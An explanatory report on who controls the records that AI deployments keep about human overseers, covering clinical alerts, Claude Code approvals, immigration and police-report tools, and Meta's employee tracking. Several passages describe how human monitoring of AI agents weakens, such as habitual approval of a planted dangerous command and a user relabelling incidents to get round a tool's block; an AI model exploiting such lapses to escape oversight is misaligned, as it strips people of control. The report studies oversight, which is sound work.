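# Who controls the data that AI deployments generate about the people who oversee them

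## Overseers, the organisations around them, and the records their work leaves

Human oversight of AI means checking what an AI system produces or does, and correcting or stopping it when it goes wrong. A doctor who reads a program's warning about a prescription and decides to keep the prescription anyway is overseeing AI. So is a programmer who lets an AI agent, a system that carries out many-step tasks on its own, run a command. In both cases the software usually records who responded, when, what the AI had proposed, what the person answered and sometimes why. These records show how the person worked as well as how the AI system performed, and an employer, a software company or a judge may later read them just to learn about the person.

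An overseer is a person whose job includes checking, approving, correcting or stopping an AI system. An oversight record is any stored trace of what the overseer did with that system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. It requires people to monitor the system and to intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. The paper treats the overseer as a role, so a radiologist who uses a diagnostic program becomes its overseer when she corrects its report. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems.

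Many overseers are therefore people who still have their old job but now do it through an AI system. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, describe experts whose work is shifting from performing tasks to supervising software that performs them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that users whose agents keep asking them for permission also become overseers, often with little support for the job.

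### Before, during and after a decision

Oversight can happen before, during or after a decision. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Before an agent started, developers wrote standing instructions, listed actions it must never take and worked out a plan with it. While it ran, they could read its log, pause it or stop it, though they rarely did, and most never looked at its reasoning unless prompted. They put most of their effort into reading and testing the finished code. Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company, and all were regular users, so other developers may divide their effort differently.

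Overseers can also check an AI system's work long after it is done. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), the overseers are tutors who read stored chats between students and an AI system and comment on the AI's answers.

Researchers also distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines a person as in the loop if the system cannot produce a decision without them, as with a mandatory sign-off, and as on the loop if they can prevent or change a decision that would otherwise go ahead. This difference affects what is recorded, because every sign-off creates a record, while someone on the loop who watches closely, finds nothing wrong and does not intervene may leave none.

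At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, an AI tool reads clinicians' notes during a visit. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that clinicians must acknowledge the tool's most serious alerts but keep the final decision. The tool and the clinicians therefore check each other's work. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, one of these clinicians credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect.

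The engineer supervises an agent such as Claude Code. In its older default mode, the agent proposes an action, such as running a command, and waits for the engineer to approve or reject it. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that from August, new sessions on most plans would instead put each action through an automated check. Engineers on those plans answer fewer prompts and do more of their oversight on the finished work.

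Some reviewers work for platforms that suspend drivers or couriers. Uber's *Driver access to the platform* (2023) describes algorithms that spot suspicious activity, with human reviewers as an extra layer of protection, and Uber (2026) promises in its Colorado policy that manual reviews will always play a role. Human reviewers can still make unsound decisions. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, an Australian tribunal ordered Uber Eats to restore a delivery rider's account because its staff had focused on his automated customer rating, which had dropped below 85%, and had not considered his side. The tribunal called this "illogical and arbitrary".

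An override is an overseer's decision to reject or change what the AI system proposed. Rubber-stamping is approving its proposals without examining them. Neither is easy to recognise from a log. An override may look like carelessness, but *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review of research on hospital software, notes that it may equally reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a justified clinical decision. An approval is just as ambiguous, since the click is the same whether or not the overseer examined the proposal.

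### Who has an interest in the records

Five parties may want to see an oversight record or keep others from seeing it: the overseer, the deployer, the vendor, regulators and courts, and the person the decision affects. The deployer is the organisation that uses the AI tool, and it is usually the overseer's employer. The vendor is the company that builds or hosts the tool. Regulators and courts may need the record to judge what happened.

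| Overseer | What the AI system puts forward | Deployer | Vendor | Person affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | An alert about a diagnosis or treatment | The clinic | The maker of the AI model, and the company that runs the medical records software | The patient |
| Engineer | A command, a plan or a piece of code | The engineer's employer | The company behind the agent | Anyone who relies on the software |
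| Suspension reviewer | A flag on an account | The platform | Often the platform itself | The driver or courier |

The suspended driver is in the weakest position of anyone in the table, because one company may run the software, employ the reviewer and keep the file. Masaar's *Digital Decisions, Tangible Consequences* (2026), a paper on technology companies' responsibility for harm, describes the general problem, in which the affected person sees an outcome but may not see the series of decisions behind it, while the company keeps the records that would explain it. The Australian rider's case depended on what Uber's staff had and had not considered, which a record of a review should show.

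### Four powers that "control" can mean

People who argue over who controls these records often mean different things by "control". The term covers at least four powers, which different parties can hold.

One is the power to decide what the software records. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. This was ordinary decision-support software, with no sign that AI was involved, but the record has the same form. The alert fired 1,243 times and clinicians overrode it 742 times. To override it, they had to choose a reason from a menu: they would repeat the measurement, review the chart, talk to the patient, order a different dose, or "other". The menu had no entry for "this alert is wrong", so whoever wrote it limited what anyone could learn by counting the reasons. Disagreement with the recommendation appeared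 among the 98 free-text comments.

The person who decides what gets recorded is probably a manager. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 professionals who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, and 87 said their organisation automatically records information about its system. Asked who sets the specifications for these records, respondents named management 48 times, and project managers and software teams 18 times. Outsiders also have some influence, since 16 respondents said their organisation has to record things it would rather not.

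Anthropic, employers and their staff can learn different things from the records. Anthropic can publish approval rates across all Claude Code users, which no single employer can see. An employer can compare its own staff, which no individual employee can do.

Control also includes the power to use the records. An employer can use the same log to repair a fault or to rank its staff. Among the organisations in the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 74% kept records to monitor or improve the system's performance, and 47% used them to monitor or improve the performance of staff. Vendors can also use records of how people supervise an AI system to train the next one, as Mitchell and colleagues note. Only 18 of the 100 survey respondents agreed that re-use of the data was a concern.

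Whoever can delete or move a record controls how long it lasts and who else gets a copy. A deployer that deletes its logs after a month may destroy the proof that an overseer raised an alarm, while one that keeps them indefinitely can bring up an old mistake years later. Insiders sometimes take this power for themselves. One respondent described people who changed records in bulk to meet their targets and changed them back after the audit. Another worried that the company's cloud provider might use the records for its own purposes.

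An overseer can have some influence over what goes into a record but none over how it is used. For example, a clinician can add a comment to the record, but that gives her no say over who reads the record or whether it counts in her appraisal.

### Help or surveillance

On the optimistic view, oversight records help overseers. A clinician can compare her decisions with what happened to her patients and learn from the difference. If she rejected an alert for a sound reason and the patient later did badly, the record can protect her. Combined objections from many overseers can also expose a bad system in a way that a single complaint cannot. Gaube and colleagues build this into their framework, in which the people handling single cases pass warnings to developers, who can retrain the system, or to compliance officers, who can order retraining. Some evidence suggests that staff and organisations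 benefit. Of the 100 professionals Chappidi and colleagues surveyed, 58 agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the changes positive. They mentioned better compliance and efficiency, and in five answers better employee wellbeing.

On the pessimistic view, the same records give employers a new way to watch and discipline people. Chappidi and colleagues coined the term "accountability capture" for how record-keeping meant to make AI accountable also changes and exposes the work of the people recorded. They build on Philip Agre's 1993 observation that organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it. Respondents wrote of an "Orwellian feeling" and of colleagues who became less active or depressed. Twenty-three respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping.

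Neither figure is strong evidence on its own. The respondents came from an online recruitment platform and reported on their organisations and colleagues, so a change that a manager calls positive may not seem positive to the person whose work is logged.

I don't think—

so a clinician's comment might begin—that this alert fits my patient. A team that maintains the alerts would read the line as a report of a fault. A manager whose target is for staff to follow the tool could read it as resistance. The two views can both be right about one log, depending on who uses it and for what.

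### The public's claim

Patients, suspended drivers and others affected by the decisions also have a claim on the records, because without them nobody can tell real oversight from rubber-stamping. *Humanwashing* (2026) complains that companies often reassure people by saying there is a "human in the loop" but seldom say what that person does. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that a declaration of oversight proves nothing until someone checks how often overseers reject the system's outputs, why, and how long they take. The paper also asks for reviews of individual cases, because a high rate of correction does not prove good oversight either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that overseers give reasons when they agree with the system, and that a sample of those agreements be audited.

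Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, but that count alone doesn't show whether they are rubber-stamping or nearly all the requests are harmless. Anthropic accepts that most probably are harmless. Two other findings make habit the likelier explanation for many of the approvals. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they do push back on some things. And when researchers swapped one request for a clearly dangerous command, only 143 of 1,053 paid testers refused it. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing manual approval, but the share who did not refuse is still large.

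Users can approve fewer of an AI agent's actions and still oversee it as closely. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users more often let the agent act without asking, and also interrupt it more often when something looks odd.

Overseers are in an awkward position because the records that best show whether they are paying attention or acting out of habit, such as time spent, reasons given and responses to planted mistakes, also reveal the most about them as individuals.

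### Evidence from people who do not oversee AI

Much of the best evidence on these questions concerns workers who are monitored by software but do not oversee AI, such as community health workers whose phones log their visits or drivers whose apps score them. There is little direct evidence on overseers. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. Faas and colleagues write that little is known about how experts experience the work, and their own study consists of four small workshops on checking an AI system's grading of student tests.

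The evidence from monitored workers is still relevant to overseers, because most overseers are workers too. Their employer can often log what they do, set targets based on the log and act on the results, and people respond to that pressure in similar ways whatever the log contains. Chappidi and colleagues describe office staff who answered attendance tracking by "coffee badging", swiping in briefly and then leaving. Amazon responded by requiring visits of at least two hours. An overseer with a target for review time can similarly leave the case on her screen and look at something else.

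The comparison is weaker on other points. A courier has no authority over the software that scores him, whereas an overseer's record includes her disagreements with a tool her employer chose and may have paid for. Engineers are often well paid and hard to replace, so they may also have more room to object. In the platform cases, the driver is the person affected by the decision and the overseer is the reviewer, whose own experience of being recorded rarely comes up.

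## How an overseer's actions become a record

An oversight record begins as an event in a program. When a clinician clicks a button, for example, the software writes a row to a database with the fields its designers chose. Much of what overseers do never produces an event, so the record depends as much on the design of the screen as on the person using it.

### From an action to an entry

Software can log how long a page stood open or how far down an overseer scrolled, but this is weak evidence of reading, because a page can be open while the overseer talks to a colleague. An analyst has to calculate how long the overseer took to answer a proposal, by subtracting the time the proposal appeared from the time the overseer answered. If the software stored only the time of the answer, nobody can recover that interval.

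Approvals and overrides are easier to record than edits because each usually has its own button. For an edit, a program can keep only the finished text, both the AI's version and the finished one, or every change with the time it was made. An investigator who has only the finished text cannot tell which words came from the AI. With both versions, she can see the overall difference but not what the overseer typed and then deleted. The record includes the overseer's reason only if the overseer typed one or chose one from a menu.

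Chappidi and colleagues distinguish passive from active recording. In passive recording, software logs inputs and user actions as they happen. In active recording, a person supplies what the software cannot collect, such as the reason for an action. Their example is the commit message, the note a programmer writes when she saves a change to shared code. Passive recording takes none of the overseer's time but misses whatever happens away from the screen. Active recording can capture the overseer's reasons, but it slows her down, and she writes them knowing that other people may read them.

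An override can also be hard to interpret without documents from outside the log. Chappidi and colleagues distinguish between records from a system, which describe how it ran, and records about it, such as risk assessments and staff training manuals. If a manual tells clinicians to override any warning that duplicates an earlier one, clinicians who override a hundred warnings in a week may be following the manual.

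### One entry, field by field

Suppose an AI tool warns a clinician that she has prescribed too much of an antibiotic for a child's weight, and she keeps the dose. The record might look like this.

| Field | Stored value | Type of recording |
|---|---|---|
| Warning shown | 12 November 2026, 10:42:07 | Passive |
| Warning answered | 12 November 2026, 10:42:51 | Passive |
| User | Clinician 0417 | Passive, from the login |
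| Patient | Case 88213 | Passive |
| Tool and version | Dose checker 3.2 | Passive |
| AI output | "Dose above maximum for 9 kg" | Passive |
| Response | Overridden | Passive, from the click |
| Reason | "Clinically justified" | Active, from a menu |
| Comment | Blank | Active, optional |

Forty-four seconds passed between the warning and the answer. In that time the clinician called a pharmacist, who told her that the higher dose is right for this infection. The call was the most careful oversight in the episode, but the entry doesn't show it and would be identical if she had spent the time on something unrelated.

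The entry also leaves out how she worked out the dose before the warning appeared. It doesn't show that 31 patients were in the waiting room and a colleague was off sick, which may be why the comment is blank. She meant that the tool's dose limit is out of date, and "Clinically justified" was the closest option on the menu. If two clinicians share a login, the entry may name the wrong person.

Dropping a field would limit what people can find out later. Without the version number, an analyst who sees overrides fall in December cannot tell whether the vendor corrected the dose limit or the clinicians stopped objecting to it. Without the text of the warning, she cannot judge whether the override was right. Sometimes the law requires a field, as with the EU rule that the logs of certain biometric systems must identify the people who verified the results.

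### Agre's theory of capture

In *Surveillance and capture*, the computer scientist Philip Agre gives a general account of how work comes to fit fields like these. He contrasts two models of privacy. The surveillance model uses visual metaphors such as Big Brother and comes from the history of secret police. The capture model uses metaphors from language and comes from the everyday practice of applied computing, in which organisations systematically rearrange what people do so that computers can track it in real time.

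The override menu fits the capture model better. A camera above the clinician's desk would film her work more or less as she does it, whereas the menu adds a step that exists mainly to produce data. Agre (2001) later argued in an essay on mobile computing that devices that depart from the capture model face difficult design trade-offs. Rearranging the work is often the easier way to get a clean record.

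Agre divided capture into five phases, which Chappidi and colleagues set out in order. The dose warning shows how each one works.

1. Analysis: someone studies an activity and breaks it into basic units that a computer can represent. Here the units are a warning, an acceptance, an override and a reason.
2. Articulation: designers decide how the units can fit together. Agre called the result a "grammar of action". In this one, a reason can follow an override, but a phone call cannot appear anywhere.
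3. Imposition: the organisation gets people to work within the grammar. It can do this through authority, with a clinic rule that every serious warning needs an answer, or through a technical barrier, with a prescription screen that stays locked until the clinician responds.
4. Instrumentation: the organisation installs the means of collecting the data, and people start to adjust to the machinery and its consequences. A clinician who notices that "clinically justified" never leads to questions may choose it every time.
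5. Elaboration: staff store the records, inspect them, merge them with others and use them to change the activity. The clinic might compare overrides with pharmacy data and add "dose limit out of date" to the menu.

Chappidi and colleagues report Agre's warning that such a grammar can distort the activity it describes, and that people may mistake the prescribed procedure for what actually happens. A manager who had only the sample entry could wrongly conclude that oversight in this clinic consists of answering warnings and doesn't include ringing the pharmacist.

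### From capture to accountability capture

Agre wrote about organisations that tracked work for their own gain. Chappidi and colleagues apply Agre's five phases to records that organisations keep because they have to answer to someone. They take their idea of accountability from Mark Bovens, who describes an actor that must explain its conduct to a forum, which can question the actor and respond. If the actor were a clinic and the forum a health regulator, the clinic's account would consist largely of what its clinicians clicked, although the regulator's questions are about the clinic.

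If a clinic's regulator wants evidence that people check the AI's advice, the clinic might add a "reviewed" button that clinicians must press before they close a file. The button provides that evidence but adds a step to the clinicians' work. Chappidi and colleagues describe a "capture within the captured", in which an algorithm already tracks what people do and the new records track both the algorithm and the people around it.

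To see whether this happens in practice, they recruited 400 working professionals with software development experience through Prolific, an online platform for finding research participants. They used a short questionnaire to identify those who reported working with or managing algorithmic systems, and invited these people to the full survey until they had 100 respondents. The respondents came from 21 countries and included developers, consultants and data analysts. Most had five years' experience or less.

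Although 87% of respondents said their organisation records automatically, 47% said it still keeps some records by hand. At least 19% had added record-keeping to systems already in use. About 16% said their organisation has to record things it would rather not, and 15% said it fails to record things it should.

A developer three years into her career can probably say whether her system writes logs. She is a less reliable source on whether executives use those logs to monitor staff, as 47% of respondents reported, or on how many colleagues evade logging, since successful evasion is hard to see. Even with a random sample of 100, the figure for resistance or evasion (23%) would be uncertain by plus or minus about eight percentage points, and members of an online panel are not a random sample. The survey also covered other software, such as purchasing and logistics systems, so its percentages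 do not apply directly to people who oversee AI.

The evidence for capture is also stronger than the evidence that accountability to outsiders drives it. The most common purpose was to monitor or improve the system's performance, followed by checking that it worked and finding faults (65%). Only 31% of respondents mentioned legal and regulatory compliance. Chappidi and colleagues can call most of this accountability because, in Bovens's model, a manager can also be a forum to which people answer, but the term then covers nearly any workplace record. Their warning does not depend on that definition. They expect organisations to add new legal record-keeping to the systems they already use for internal monitoring, which could put the regulator's evidence and the manager's appraisal data in the same log.

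Chappidi and colleagues take the low concern about re-use of the data (18%) as a sign that organisations have not thought enough about their records. Another possible explanation is that many respondents build or manage the systems and expect the records to be about someone else.

### Reasons for rejecting, none for accepting

Software can also require a reason for one decision and not for its opposite. The Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) that recommends the next immigration action an official should consider. Privacy International, a campaign group that spent a year making freedom of information requests about the tool, reports in *Automating the hostile environment* that officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and that they have longer to change a rejection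 than an acceptance. The group argues that this design, together with targets and backlogs, encourages rubber-stamping.

Asian Lite (2024) published a news report with a similar account of the training manuals. To accept a recommendation, an official clicks one button and confirms that the case is up to date on other Home Office systems. The Home Office declined to comment on whether this creates a bias towards accepting.

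The Home Office defended the tool to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates freedom of information. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) quotes the ministry's reply that IPIC only makes recommendations, that staff are encouraged to reject any action they consider inappropriate, and that there are no targets for acceptances or rejections. Accepting a recommendation does not carry it out, because an official still has to enter the action in the main casework system. The Home Office also says the tool is "not trained", and officials describe it as rules-based, so it may not count as AI in the modern sense, but the record has the same form either way.

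These answers do not address the uneven demand for reasons. An official with no target for acceptances may still have a backlog, and typing an explanation takes time. The Home Office's best point is that accepting also takes some work. Outsiders cannot easily compare the work of accepting with that of rejecting, because the ICO allowed the ministry to redact parts of the user guides.

Asking officials to explain rejections is sensible, since their explanations can show the people who write the rules where the rules go wrong. But a wrongful enforcement action that began with an IPIC recommendation usually involves an acceptance, for which no reason is recorded, so the record is least detailed where a migrant is most likely to need it. Asking officials to explain a random sample of their acceptances would fill part of this gap without slowing every case. The issue is still current, as *Automated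 Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) lists IPIC among the tools on trial or in use in the immigration system.

### The draft that Axon did not keep

The American company Axon sells body cameras and evidence software to police forces. Its tool Draft One turns the audio from an officer's camera into a draft police report. The officer is the overseer, since she has to correct the draft and vouch for the result.

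In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published an investigation based on public records and Axon's manuals. It found that Draft One kept neither the AI's first draft nor any later version. If a police force used another company's records system, officers pasted the text into that system, and the draft disappeared when they closed the window. An Axon product manager had said at a roundtable that drafts were not kept "by design", because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and for attorneys' offices.

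Another Axon employee pointed out that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every draft. EFF replied that a Draft One report, unlike a word-processor draft, has two authors. If a report states that a suspect made a threatening gesture, a court may need to know whether the officer added the gesture or the software inferred it from the audio. EFF is right, but Axon has some reason to worry, because a defence lawyer who had the first draft could treat any line in it as something the officer had once said.

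California responded with SB 524, which LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025) lists as passed on 10 October 2025. The California Public Defenders Association was the bill's source. Its director argued that everyone in the legal system deserves to know who wrote a police report, according to *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*, a press release from the Office of Senator Jesse Arreguín.

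The law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524* requires police forces to keep the first draft, produced by the AI alone, for as long as they keep the official report. They must also keep an audit trail that identifies at least the person who used the AI and any footage the report was based on. The law does not require a log of edits. Each report must include a notice that AI helped to write it and a signature from the officer, who verifies that the facts are true. The draft does not count as the officer's statement, which addresses Axon's concern. The California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025), an official analysis, lists this protection among the Assembly's amendments, which also narrowed the audit trail.

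Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) now describes an option to keep the original draft, with a release date of December 2025. The option is off by default, and Axon says this avoids storing drafts before a force has updated its policies. Axon still does not save the versions that officers edit. It has addressed another of EFF's complaints, that forces apparently could not export a list of the officers who used the tool. The guide now describes a usage report that covers all users.

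Even with the option switched on, comparing the first draft with the final report can mislead. Before Draft One writes anything, officers can type or dictate extra details, which the software includes in the draft. Axon's log records that an officer added details but not what they were. If the draft contains a detail that nobody mentioned on the recording, an investigator therefore cannot tell whether the officer supplied it or the AI made it up.

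Each request for a draft leaves a more revealing log entry, which lists the officer's name, her IP address (the network address of her computer), the recordings she used, the type of incident, the level of the charge and whether she made an arrest. By default, Draft One does not work for felonies or arrests. If an officer tries to use it for a felony, is blocked and then relabels the incident to get round the restriction, the log shows both attempts, and Axon points this out to administrators.

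The officer's signature is an active record, though she types only her name. The log also stores the full statement above it, by default a declaration that she reviewed the report in detail and is willing to testify to its accuracy. She can copy up to half of a draft, 250 characters at a time, before the software makes her sign.

Police forces can require officers to change 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words before they submit a report. Axon counts moved words as changed, so an officer could meet the requirement by reordering sentences without correcting anything. A force that later cited the changes as proof of careful review would be relying on a number produced by its own requirement.

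Each police force's small choices also affect what people can learn. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office puts a line at the bottom of each AI-written report disclosing that AI was used. When EFF asked for these reports, a keyword search found more than 3,000 from December 2024 to March 2025. EFF cites the police in Lafayette, Indiana, as an example of a force that does not require such a line, and they told EFF they could not produce a list.

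### What workplace assistants and coding agents store

Axon discards the notes that officers type. In *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*, Illingworth (2026) found from company documentation in September that Microsoft and OpenAI keep what employees type into their workplace assistants. Microsoft's compliance software, Purview, audits every interaction with its Copilot assistant. Copies of prompts and answers go into a hidden folder in the employee's own mailbox, where compliance staff can search them. According to OpenAI's documentation for business customers, its logs capture "Work user prompts and agent responses". Illingworth adds that no employer has yet been shown to have disciplined someone for what they typed into such a tool.

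Logs like these blur the line between passive and active recording. An employee who types "are you sure about the March figure?" means to check the AI's work, not to make a statement, but the software stores her doubt in her own words. That is better evidence of oversight than an item chosen from a menu. If she instead checks the figure against a spreadsheet and finds it correct, she may type nothing, and the prompt log won't show that she checked.

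Approvals are a different kind of data from prompts. An engineer may allow a coding agent to run a command with a single keypress. The OpenAI wording that Illingworth quotes does not mention approvals. Anthropic can count these decisions across all Claude Code users, but counting them doesn't require recording the engineer's reason or the command, so a count cannot show whether a particular approval was sound.

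Engineers now do more of their oversight by checking finished code, and logs capture this poorly. Running a test can leave an entry, but reading a file carefully looks much the same in a log as leaving it open without reading it. The commit message may be the only place where an engineer writes down what she checked, if she includes it at all.

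## Who holds the records, who can read them, and where they go next

An engineer who approves a coding agent's command sees the request and her answer on her screen. Her employer and the vendor may each hold a copy of both. Either can pass the data to other companies or use it to train a model, and each time the data moves, the engineer is likely to know less about who is reading it. The table shows a common path for data from a workplace AI tool, though contracts and settings differ.

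| Where the record is | Who can read it | Are people named? | How long it lasts | What the overseer can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer's screen | The overseer | Yes | Until she or an administrator deletes the history | Her own sessions |
| The deployer's systems | Administrators, compliance staff and managers with access | Usually | As long as the deployer's settings or the law require | Whatever the deployer shows her |
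| The vendor's servers | Vendor staff with permission, and software that classifies sessions | Records belong to an account, while published figures cover groups | As long as the contract allows | Usually her own history, but not how the vendor classified it |
| Other companies | Whoever receives the data | Sometimes, by name and email address | Up to the recipient, unless a law or contract limits it | Often nothing, because she doesn't know the copy exists |
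| A training dataset | The model's developers | Depends on what the developers removed | Possibly as long as the model is in use | In practice, nothing |

### The employer's console

Compliance staff can search the employee prompts that Microsoft's software copies, and administrators influence which records exist. Anthropic's managed settings let administrators choose one permission mode for everyone in the organisation. Garner Health used these settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. In auto mode, software checks the agent's actions, so the log contains fewer human decisions. A manager who compared this year's approvals with last year's could mistake a change of setting for a change in how carefully people work.

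How long a record is kept usually depends on the vendor's contract with the deployer and on settings that administrators choose. The overseer has no part in either. Sometimes a law overrides both, as California's rule on AI-drafted police reports does.

In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) surveyed American full-time workers and found that fewer than half had received formal guidelines about what data their employer may collect or how the employer may use it. They also cite an OECD survey in which 75% of American firms said they collect data on workers through monitoring tools, and 90% of those firms said workers cannot opt out.

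### What the vendor can see

A vendor can compare people across thousands of employers, but how much it knows about each person depends on what it sells. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company can follow a piece of work in Claude Code from start to finish and link requests across sessions, because it runs that product itself. When other companies use Anthropic's API to build its models into their own products, Anthropic sees separate actions and can't reliably group them into sessions.

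If a clinic's alert tool calls a model through an API, the model's maker may receive the clinician's notes but no record that she overrode the warning. The company that runs the medical records software would hold that record.

For the study, Anthropic used a tool that it describes as privacy-preserving to analyse millions of interactions. It compared new and experienced users among people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. New users ran about 20% of sessions with full auto-approval, which means that the agent never stopped to ask permission. Experienced users did so in over 40% of sessions, a level that users reach after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, a turn being the stretch between the agent starting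 work and stopping. More experienced users interrupted it in about 9%.

Anthropic concludes that as people learn to use the agent, they move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but The Decoder interprets the same rise in interruptions as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Even at 9%, users don't interrupt ten turns out of eleven, and the log doesn't record whether they were watching during those turns. The comparison is also weak because anyone who has run hundreds of sessions within a few months is a heavy user, and may have worked differently from casual users from the first day.

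Human oversight was also less common in more complex tasks. On Anthropic's API, 87% of the agent's actions in the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

In August, Anthropic also published figures on users' settings. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. An employer could find such rules on its own engineers' machines, but it could not learn from those machines that about half of all active users had written one. That matters a lot if the employer is deciding whether to discipline an engineer for writing such a rule.

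Vendors can also judge the quality of a person's work. In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic used a model to read the transcripts of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people and rate each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. The rating took into account how precisely the person gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them. The last two criteria come close to measuring oversight. In about 70% of sessions, the model also inferred the user's occupation from clues such as file names and vocabulary.

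Sessions by users the model rated as novices met the strictest measure of success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users it rated intermediate or higher. Anthropic checked some of the model's labels against telemetry, the data the software collects automatically, and found that more than 90% of the sessions labelled as writing or changing code did show code changes. This supports the labels for type of work but does little to validate the expertise ratings. Anthropic also reports that its classifiers agreed with a stronger model on most sessions. That may be accurate enough for averages over hundreds of thousands of sessions and still leave many individual ratings wrong.

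Anthropic published only group results, so a user who reads the report can learn how novices fare in general but not how she was rated. An employer that stores its staff's prompts could use a model to rate each employee by name in the same way, based on only a few sessions per person.

Anthropic also employs some of the people who use its agent, so it can learn more about how its staff oversee the agent than few other deployers can about theirs. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among its internal users fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Another company would have to guess whether its engineers had become careless or the agent had improved. Anthropic could compare the fall with the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks, which doubled over the same months.

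Outsiders mostly have to rely on figures that vendors choose to publish, though Anthropic has begun to give other researchers access. Its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot with three groups that Anthropic chose: a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

### Monitoring products that pass data on

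Some employers also install software that tracks working time, location or computer activity. *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, describes how researchers at Vanderbilt, Northeastern and the University of California, Berkeley, tested where that data goes. They signed up as an employer for nine widely used products, including Hubstaff, Deputy and Time Doctor 2, then logged in as a worker and captured what the software sent out.

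All nine products sent data that identified the worker, such as names and email addresses, to outside companies. The researchers documented 121 instances, involving Facebook, Google, Microsoft and the advertising company AppLovin. The products also sent online activity, including device information and browsing data, to 145 third-party domains, some of them belonging to the Russian search company Yandex. A third of the products could track a worker's precise location while the app ran in the background or after the worker finished for the day. The companies that make the products did not clearly disclose the sharing.

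This is strong evidence about what leaves the device, because the researchers observed the transmissions themselves rather than relying on privacy policies. It cannot establish what the recipients did with the data. An email address sent to an analytics service may never reach anyone who makes decisions about the worker.

The nine products monitor workers in general, not AI oversight specifically, but an employer can run one on the laptop an engineer uses to supervise an agent. The employer's contract with the AI vendor may carefully cover her prompts while the time-tracking app sends her name, address and browsing data elsewhere. Employers may not know this either, since the researchers had to intercept the traffic to find out.

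### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

In April 2026 Meta began recording how its employees use their computers, to train AI agents. Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, described the plan on 21 April, citing a memo seen by Reuters. Software on US employees' work computers would capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots on a set list of apps and websites. Meta's models still had difficulty with basic actions such as using dropdown menus, and Meta told staff in the memo that they could help just by doing their daily work. Meta said it would not use the data for any other purpose.

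Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* adds that Meta ruled out using the data in performance reviews. When an employee asked about opting out, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." The list of apps included Gmail, and he suggested that anyone with concerns might avoid checking personal email at work. Meta excluded its European staff because of privacy and labour protections there. In the same week, it confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce.

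Bosworth's memo also predicted that agents would take over most tasks, leaving staff to guide them, check their output and improve them. The employees whose clicks Meta was collecting would then become overseers, and records of how they reviewed the agents' work would be an obvious next source of training data.

TNW's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026) reports that flyers calling the programme an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" appeared in several American offices on 12 May. The flyers pointed staff to a petition and cited the National Labor Relations Act, which protects the right of American workers to organise. In Britain, Meta employees had already started a union drive. heise's *After protests* reports that some employees repeatedly ignored the software's request for consent and others found ways to switch it off in their device settings.

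Meta made concessions in June. Staff could pause the recording for 30 minutes before it restarted automatically. People who handled sensitive content, had bandwidth problems at home or worked in the field with limited access to power could apply for an exemption. Meta also promised to summarise activity instead of recording the exact words people typed, and said that only a few engineers could access the raw data.

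WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* reports that on 22 June a Meta engineer warned colleagues that anyone inside the company could open the databases of collected information. Meta suspended the programme that day (also reported in Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*). A spokesperson said Meta had no indication that employees had accessed the data improperly. Turner's *Meta Pauses AI Training Scheme Over Employee Data Access* reports that the petition had nearly 2,000 signatures.

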